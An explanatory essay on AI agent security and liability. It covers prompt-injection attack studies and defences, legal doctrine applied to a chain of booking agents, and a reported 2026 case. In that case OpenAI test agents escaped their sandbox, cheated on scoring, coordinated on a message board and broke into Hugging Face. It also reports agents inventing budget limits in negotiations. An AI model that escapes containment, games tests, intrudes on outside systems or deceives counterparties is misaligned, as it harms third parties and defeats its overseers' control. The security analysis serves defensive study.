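Newer models are harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safeguards outside the model can also help a lot. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's own tests of a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

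A 0.5% success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets may resist every attempt and a good attacker learns from each failure.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) measured this kind of persistence. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents that shared notes could make up to 320 attempts to get the target agent to use a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, withstood every attempt in 66 scenarios. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, each did so in only one.

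The attacker's ability made a large difference. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in almost every scenario. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke through in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. A model that resists today's attackers may therefore fail against more capable ones in future. However, the results probably overstate how often such an attack on a deployed agent would cause real damage, because Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's external defences and the requested actions were harmless, which gave the models less reason to refuse.

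### Separating the plan from the data

Filters and training depend on recognising an attack. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, restricts what injected text can do even when nobody recognises it. It separates planning from reading and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the traveller asks an email agent to find the hotel's latest message and send the check-in time to her sister. An agent built this way could proceed as follows:

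1. A planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the check-in time, looks up the sister's address in the contacts and sends her the time.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source. The traveller's request and contacts count as trusted, and the hotel's email does not.
3. A second model, kept in quarantine, reads the email and returns the check-in time. It has no tools. The time keeps the email's "untrusted" label.
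4. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against a rule that the recipient must come from the traveller or her contacts. The sister's address passes, so the message goes out.

If the email contains a hidden request to forward the traveller's whole inbox to a stranger, the planning model never receives the request, and the quarantined model cannot send anything. If she instead asks the agent to reply to an address given in the email, that address carries an "untrusted" label, so the software blocks the message or asks her to approve it.

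Injected text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong check-in time, which the sister would then receive. CaMeL limits which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but it doesn't make the data any more accurate, so ordinary errors can still spread along a chain.

The protection also depends on the labels following the data everywhere. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe two gaps in CaMeL's tracking through which private information could escape without its label, and note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete. They built a system that does have one, which a computer has checked. In tests on banking tasks, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. (Even a correct proof about labels can't guarantee that someone chose the right rules for using them.)

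### What the protection costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker with a modest budget. The attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds and saw only how often it worked. The table shows results for seven of the defences with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that is easy to mislead.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed when not attacked | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
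|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 47% | 7% | 15% |
| Progent | Restricts tools | 63% | 8% | 8% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tools and uses a judge model | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| ROPE | Tracks sources | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning and tracks sources | 26% | 0% | 0% |

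PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones. The defences that limited the agent's actions resisted adapted attacks much better. CaMeL was the most secure overall, with adapted attacks succeeding at most 1.8% of the time on any of the five models in the main comparison. But it cut completed tasks by a third to three-fifths, depending on the model. ROPE looks like a better compromise, but several of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed it, so an independent test would be useful.

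Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on the model and the expected attacker. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, adapted attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 70% to 40%. Few companies would accept that drop for a restaurant search, but some might for bank transfers, especially if they expect attackers as persistent as those of Kurakin and colleagues.

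Vague requests make filtering harder, and people often use agents because they don't want to spell out every step. When users told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past the PIGuard filter 54% of the time, though this figure comes from only 24 cases. When users specified the action and its details themselves, the rate was 17%. A plausible explanation is that a harmful instruction looks like any other when the agent is supposed to take instructions from the document.

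### Restricting what an agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task requires. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a customer's support ticket. The assistant needs to read the ticket but not to send email, so a request in the ticket to email someone should fail even if the model tries to obey it. According to Trent, the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies also called for least privilege in guidance published in May 2026 and recommended starting with low-risk tasks.

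Someone has to decide what each task requires. Progent can use a language model to write and update the restrictions, which saves work but gives attackers another model to mislead. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks on this step succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The restrictions can also be too tight: Ma and colleagues found that Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 47% to 7% on a second set of more open-ended tasks.

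A rule of thumb for builders is never to let one agent have all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection, because the untrusted content carries the instruction and the outward channel carries away the data. David C recommends a related rule, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could.

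In a chain, builders have to apply these rules to all the agents together. One agent may read web pages, a second may hold customer records and a third may send email. None of them breaks the rule alone, but if they pass text to one another freely, the chain has all three ingredients. The rule about private data also does little against sabotage such as the erasure of the hotel's bookings, which didn't require stealing anything.

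A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only the files, tools and network addresses its operator allows. It is useful for MCP servers that run on a person's own computer, because these normally have the same access to files as that person. The operator can also allow connections to a hotel and an airline and block all others, which leaves an attacker fewer places to send stolen data. *Tether* (2026) combines a sandbox with a policy engine and includes machine-checked proofs. But a sandbox can't prevent damage through a connection that the agent needs for its job, such as the specialist agent's connection to the reservation system in the hotel case.

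### Checking each action before it runs

Another option is to check every tool call just before it happens. Software compares the planned action with a set of rules and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. For example, a company could allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase.

Builders have had to write such checks separately for each agent platform. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to make them portable. It defines hooks, points in an agent's loop where separate software can step in and enforce a policy (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*). Version 0.1.0 came out in May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), whose company helped to develop it. In September, OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had taken over the standard as a donation. The version number suggests that much may still change, and a company could still use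 the common hooks to enforce poor rules.

The rules can be fixed, or a second model can judge each action. Google has a judge in preview that can block tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). A judge can handle situations that no fixed rule anticipates, but attackers can try to mislead the judge as well as the agent. In Ma and colleagues' tests of DRIFT, which includes a judge model, adapted attacks succeeded more than twice as often as fixed ones on all five models. A fixed refund limit doesn't have this weakness, as long as every refund is checked against it and the agent can't change it.

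Most of these defences protect a company from mistakes by its own agents. The hotel can't see whether the specialist in Singapore runs in a sandbox or separates planning from reading. CaMeL's labels would probably be lost at the handoff unless both companies used the same system and trusted each other's labels. If the specialist were hostile, its operator could switch off any safeguards. The hotel would then have to rely on limits in its own reservation system, which apply to every request no matter why the agent sent it.

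## Why might no one be liable for what a chain does?

If those limits fail as well, the hotel can only try to recover its €12,000 afterwards, and its claim could fail in three ways. The hotel may never find out which company ran the agent that erased the bookings. It may know the company but be unable to prove that the company was careless, or that the carelessness caused the loss. Or it may prove both and still get nothing, because the law doesn't compensate that kind of loss or the company has no money. Each leaves a liability gap, but they need different remedies. Better logs could help with the first two but not the third.

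### A company's own chatbot

A mistake by an AI system doesn't by itself create a gap in liability. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. Air Canada then refused the discount because it did not accept applications after travel, as another page of its website correctly stated.

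In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for an inaccurate answer from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It applied ordinary negligence law, finding that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

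None of the three gaps arose, because everyone knew whose chatbot it was, a screenshot showed what it had written, and the airline could pay. In a law firm's analysis, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) caution that the decision doesn't bind American courts and came from a straightforward consumer dispute. The decision is also a limited guide to chains, because it involved one company whose system misinformed its own customer, while the hotel was not a customer of any company behind the two agents.

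### The single-agent assumption

Srinivasan argued in June 2026 that current liability rules assume a single agent. They hold the developer, deployer or user liable for any harm, which works only if a human authorised that particular system to act and someone can identify its developer. In the hotel case, nobody at the French company chose the specialist agent, and the hotel may not know the specialist exists.

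Other scholars think AI autonomy creates no gap in existing law. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a white paper from CodeX, Stanford's legal informatics centre, Gervais and Nay argue that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it without treating the system as a person. Otherwise, each company could use the system's autonomy as an excuse. Courts already infer people's intent from their conduct, because they can't look inside anyone's mind, and they attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

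Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, rejects "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is too disruptive for existing law. Herbosch argues that AI agents mostly raise the same problems as traditional products, so tort law needs only targeted refinements, mainly for very complex systems and for those that bring large benefits to third parties.

Gervais and Nay mainly argue that some company should answer for what an agent does. Srinivasan accepts this but doubts that a court could tell which company should, or how much each contributed to the harm.

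### Who was the principal?

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. Its best-known form, *respondeat superior*, makes employers liable for harm that their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. It is closely related to agency law, in which a "principal" authorises an "agent" to act. (Lawyers used these words for people long before AI agents existed.)

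Gervais and Nay apply the same logic to AI. A company that gives its agent a broad instruction, such as to negotiate the best available terms, takes on the risk of how the agent uses that freedom, so giving the agent more autonomy should increase the company's liability. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who fears that companies could instead avoid liability by failing to control their AI. He argues that a principal's liability depends on how much it controls the agent.

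Both can be right, because the law treats employees and independent contractors differently. An employer has the right to control how an employee works, and usually has to pay for harm the employee carelessly causes on the job. A homeowner who hires a plumber has no such control, and usually doesn't have to pay if the plumber carelessly harms someone else.

Gervais and Nay's argument is therefore strongest when a company uses its own agents. The specialist agent looks more like the plumber. If the two agents communicated through A2A, the French company could not see the specialist's tools or plan. The Singapore company is the more natural principal, since it built and ran the specialist, but it could argue that its agent was doing a job for the French company.

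Under agency law, Kolt explains, a human agent may usually appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. The first agent must then answer to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An AI agent can't do this because it has no money and nobody can sue it. It is also unclear whether the French company consented, since it built an agent that could choose specialists but never approved this particular one. Even if the rule applied, it would protect the principal rather than an outsider like the hotel.

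Kolt sees a deeper mismatch between agency law and AI agents. The law relies on pay, supervision and penalties to keep human agents loyal. AI agents may not respond to money or punishment, and they often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Kolt concludes that agency law can clarify these problems but probably can't solve all of them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that the debate also draws heavily on the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain. A German court would start from different rules.

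A developer can also give a shopping agent instructions, hidden from the user, to favour certain shops. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" because they influence the agent but fit none of agency law's categories. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that gaps remain, especially for the companies that develop the models.

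### Who assembled the product?

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. If a bicycle's brakes fail, the injured rider can often claim against the bicycle maker, and against the brake supplier if the brakes were defective. Under the American component parts doctrine, the supplier of a sound part is generally not liable for harm caused by the finished product unless the supplier played a substantial role in fitting the part into that product.

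Srinivasan objects that this doctrine assumes fixed parts that someone chose in advance, whereas the parts of a chain can change from one task to the next. The French company is the closest thing to an assembler, but it never selected the specialist. It could argue that its agent worked properly until someone else's failed. The Singapore company could reply that its agent worked properly but received an incomplete handoff. If a court believed both, it might find no defective product.

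Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, partly answer this by comparing the companies that may separately train a model, adapt it and offer it to users to the companies that together produce a consumer product, each with duties that depend on its role. They would take a similar approach when the "user" prompting the model is another AI agent. But the companies in their example, which concerns defamation, develop one model in stages before anyone uses it. The French and Singapore companies never worked on a common product.

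Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants in the United States, where manufacturers are liable for manufacturing defects, such as a missing bolt, however careful they were. To prove a design defect, by contrast, a claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The proposal might help the hotel if poor training data led the specialist to overwrite the week, but not if the missing reservation number was the only cause.

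### Whose care failed?

If the hotel sued for negligence, a developer might reply that nobody could have foreseen such an unusual series of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by AI agents, argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. The defence is also weakened because only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact path to it. Anyone who lets an agent edit hotel bookings can foresee that it might change the wrong ones, even though nobody could have predicted that this agent would erase these bookings.

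It is also getting harder for companies to say that their agents surprised them. Gervais and Nay report 100 negotiations between AI agents in which the agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A company that knows of such results can hardly say it could not have foreseen its own negotiating agent misleading someone. However, these were controlled tests, and Claude Code designed and ran them with little human direction.

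An agent's lack of intentions wouldn't prevent liability either if courts adopted one of the two objective standards Ayres and Balkin propose. A court can presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ask whether the people responsible for the program took reasonable care. A company should not owe less care because it replaced a person with an AI agent. A careful booking clerk would have asked for the reservation number, so a company whose agent failed to ask shouldn't escape liability just because software has no intentions.

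Ayres and Balkin's proposal is most useful in areas such as defamation, where liability can depend on what someone knew or intended. It changes less in the hotel case, because negligence law already uses an objective standard. The harder problem there is deciding whose care fell short. The French company built an agent that left out the reservation number, and the Singapore company built one that didn't ask for it. The hotel used a reservation system that let an outside agent erase a week of bookings without approval. Each could have prevented the loss, and each could say that it expected another to do so. The American model developer is a less likely target, since it probably knew nothing about how either company would use its model, and the specialist may not have used that model at all.

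Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved a patient who was already ill. Some courts deal with this by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. If a doctor's error cut that chance from 60% to 20%, the patient might receive 40% of the full damages. *Operational Agency* (2026) also notes that courts routinely handle complex causation in cases about pollution and medicines.

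The comparison with medicine works for some questions about AI, such as whether a better-trained agent would have asked for the number. But patients usually know which hospital treated them and can often get their medical records, whereas the only record of what the specialist agent did is in Singapore, held by a company that may not want to share it.

### Who contributed what?

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end. Even then, if several companies were careless, a court may be able to treat them as joint wrongdoers, and the hotel would not have to find a single culprit.

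Dividing fault among the companies in a chain requires evidence against each one. Srinivasan accepts that this could work in theory. But without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, a claimant can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for deciding each company's share.

Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In the California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. However, the victim had already shown that both hunters were careless, and both were in court. The hotel would first have to bring everyone who might have caused the harm to court and show that each of them was careless.

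Two other ideas have similar limits. *Acting with AI* (2026) points to an American rule that can make someone liable for substantially assisting another's wrong, and argues that interaction logs could provide the evidence. The rule suits companies that planned a service together better than companies whose agents met by chance. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests corporate law as a model, because a firm is liable as a whole, so nobody has to divide the blame among its employees. But the companies in the hotel case don't belong to one firm.

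Even with good evidence, people may divide fault in ways that hurt the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. The participants read descriptions of accidents involving generative AI, including one about lost data, and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% blamed the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system could not bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured the shift.

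Such a shift could cost the hotel a lot if the court finds that the hotel should have protected its reservation system better. In most American states, a victim's share of the fault reduces the compensation, and in many states a victim above a certain share gets nothing. In the few states that keep the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. The participants were not real jurors, who hear evidence and deliberate together, so the effect in court could be larger or smaller.

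Nguyen and colleagues treated the model developer and the deployer as one party, reasoning that two companies can agree by contract how to share the risk. This makes sense when companies choose their partners, but in the hotel case the booking agent accepted the Singapore company's standard terms without negotiation.

### Which gaps survive?

The weakest argument for a liability gap is that no one is responsible when an AI agent acts autonomously. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected a version of this argument, California now bans it as a defence, and Srinivasan doesn't rely on it.

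The problem of identifying who is responsible remains mainly in chains that cross company lines. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on tasks spread over thousands of subagents, whose decisions no human can easily reconstruct. Weinstock and two colleagues compare high-risk agents with no identifiable responsible party to wolves rather than to dogs with owners. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations, have always acted through people whom the law can find and question. Some AI agents have no such person behind them.

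The specialist agent has an owner, but the hotel might have trouble finding out who it is. The French company's log doesn't record who ran the specialist. The hotel would need the access records from its own reservation system, or the French company's copy of the terms its agent accepted. If the specialist had passed the job on to yet another agent, the French company might know nothing about that agent.

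The proof gap is probably the most serious for chains, and even Gervais and Nay concede part of it. They write that proving specific negligence may be unrealistic when systems are opaque, even if the harm was foreseeable. As one remedy, they suggest that courts draw an adverse inference, assuming the worst about a defendant that controls a system but can't explain what it did. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did something similar on a small scale when it accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight because Air Canada gave no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been.

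An adverse inference works best against a defendant that should have the missing evidence. The French company never had the specialist's records, although a court might still blame it for hiring an agent without asking for them. The Singapore company has the records, but the hotel first has to bring that company before a court. New EU rules make some things easier to prove, but they don't cover every kind of claim.

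The replies from Herbosch, Gervais and Nay, and Ayres and Balkin help least with the third gap. The hotel's lost income is probably a pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't follow from an injury to a person or damage to property. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for such losses, partly because one mistake can cost a very large number of people money. Moffatt also lost only money, but had relied, as a customer, on information from a company, which is a recognised exception. The hotel had not relied on anything the French or Singapore company told it. It might have a stronger claim where the law treats its deleted records as damaged property, and the guest who lost his photographs faces the same uncertainty.

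A court can also rule for the hotel against a company that has no money. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or compensation funds, because a company held responsible for an agent's conduct may be unable to pay. They also note that several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The hotel could easily name such a company in a lawsuit, but the company might have no assets to pay with.

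## How is American law being tested?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This should be an easier case than the hotel's, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents, kept detailed records and can afford to pay. But it is unclear whether American law entitles anyone to compensation, and neither of the two lawsuits brought so far over the breach asks for damages.

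### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through an internal store of software packages. They left one another notes there, which grew into a message board, and they used flaws in the store to reach the internet.

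Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring software would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face partly to look for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's software did not check the agents' methods, so the attack did not raise their scores.

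In effect, the agents had built their own chain, with some assigning work to others. One agent stopped because it doubted that the attack was allowed. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which didn't pay them but could redact non-public information from their report. California's lawsuit refers only to "hundreds" of agents. Hugging Face's first statement gave a figure of more than 17,000, but that was the number of recorded events, not agents.

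Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ mostly because they start from different points. Hugging Face recovered actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July, about four and a half days, but says they were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says those systems were compromised from 11 to 13 July. California also alleges about two and a half days.

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest list of what the agents took. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials for its cloud, messaging and code systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July while the company was still investigating, mentioned only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It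 reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets.

What OpenAI knew, and when, matters most for the lawsuits. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the package store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents crashed the store on 4 July, OpenAI removed the access they had gained, then resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

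Another alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach the next day, and it made its role public on 21 July. OpenAI says it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, and the two then matched their evidence. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, so OpenAI's and California's accounts may partly describe the same events.

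Other developers have had similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

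### What California's AB 316 rules out

OpenAI's most obvious defence is that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A California law, AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the Civil Code), has barred one version of this defence since 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

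AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A claimant still has to find a law that the defendant broke and prove every part of the claim. AB 316 also lets defendants present other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

If the hotel could sue the French company under California law, the company couldn't argue that its booking agent had acted on its own, but it could still blame the Singapore company or the hotel. The hotel might also have to argue about the word "used", because the French company clearly used its own booking agent, but it is less clear that it used a specialist picked by that agent.

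AB 316 also does not divide a loss between several companies. A separate California rule makes negligent defendants jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as lost income, but liable only for their own share of harms such as distress. The hotel could therefore recover its whole loss from either company, less any share for its own fault, if it proved that company's negligence and overcame the limits on claims for pure economic loss.

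It is harder to say what counts as a "defence" under AB 316. Some laws apply only to someone who acted knowingly, and the claimant has to prove it. If OpenAI replies that its staff did not know about the break-in, it is disputing the claimant's proof rather than offering an excuse. A court might decide that this is the forbidden argument in other words, or that AB 316 doesn't cover it. The ruling could matter a great deal in a hacking case.

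### Two lawsuits without a claim for damages

| | LASST v. OpenAI | People v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Plaintiff | A non-profit law group | California's attorney general |
| Main claims | Unfair competition, based mainly on California's computer crime law | Unfair competition, based on misleading statements about testing, and public nuisance |
| Seeks | Court orders and legal fees | Court orders, penalties and the surrender of gains |

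Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. Section 502 allows the owner of a computer to sue, but LASST doesn't own any of the computers involved, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs can use that law to obtain court orders and recover money the defendant took from them, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

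They must also have lost money or property themselves. LASST alleges that its staff put aside other work to spend dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. LASST's case for standing looks weaker because it chose to give briefings about an attack on someone else, whereas the association was helping members affected by the policy. LASST may have the same difficulty with AB 316, which refers to harm to the plaintiff.

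LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, acknowledges that Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit".

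California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without showing that the breach cost the state anything. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping. This claim concerns what OpenAI told people, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the attack.

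The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. California courts have interpreted it quite broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for cleaning up lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The public authorities did not have to trace the paint in each home to a particular company. A similar approach could help with chains of agents when nobody can tell which company's agent did what. But the remedy is to remove the danger, so a business like the hotel would not recover its lost income.

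California has to show that the danger extends beyond Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. A loss of control isn't necessarily a break-in, so we can't tell from this figure how many outsiders were harmed.

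California is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted eighty losses of control, the penalties would come to only $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have some freedom in how they count. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of a very large number of communications.

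OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab faces. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by 6 December, so the plaintiffs' claims remain allegations.

More cases may follow. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that the company "may have violated State and federal law", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June and on 28 September asked a court to block the development of new models without independent oversight.

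### Did OpenAI intend to break in?

Hugging Face could sue for compensation under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The act is mainly a criminal law against hacking, but it also lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. It covers the cost of investigating an attack and restoring systems, which probably makes up much of Hugging Face's loss. Victims have two years to sue, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028.

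The difficulty is intent, because the provisions that best fit the breach apply to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Malice isn't required, so Delangue's remark wouldn't defeat a claim. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen Hugging Face as a target, or to have known about the attack while it was happening.

A claimant could try to prove that OpenAI's staff had the knowledge the law requires. LASST makes this argument under California law, alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness is more than carelessness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is probably true and deliberately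 avoid confirming it.

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the best evidence for this in OpenAI's own account. The staff knew that agents were using the package store to move through the network. If they had also suspected that the agents were attacking outside companies and had chosen not to check, that could be wilful blindness. But OpenAI's report describes the activity the staff investigated as internal, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. On the published evidence, the decision looks more like a serious misjudgement. Emails and messages that LASST obtains during the lawsuit could change that assessment.

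Alternatively, a claimant could point to the agents' own reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal. If a human employee had written that while hacking a company as part of the job, a court could attribute the employee's intent to the employer. Gervais and Nay's approach would lead to a similar result, as would Ayres and Balkin's presumption that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

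Courts may be reluctant to apply these ideas to the CFAA. Its wording applies to criminal as well as civil cases, and judges generally read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. An agent's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of what caused its actions. The CFAA excludes claims for negligent design of software, so OpenAI could argue that a leaky testing environment falls under that exclusion.

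Section 502 fits somewhat better because it covers causing a computer to be accessed as well as accessing it, so a claimant wouldn't have to treat the agents' actions as OpenAI's own. The claimant would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which again raises the question of how far AB 316 reaches.

### How a negligence claim would run

A negligence claim avoids the question of intent. Hugging Face would instead have to prove carelessness, causation and a loss that the law compensates.

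The failure of care may be the easiest part to prove. OpenAI had told highly capable agents to find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards off, and it had several warnings that they were getting out. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It could argue that it had to turn those guardrails off to measure the models' real abilities, but a monitor that only alerted staff would have affected the measurement much less.

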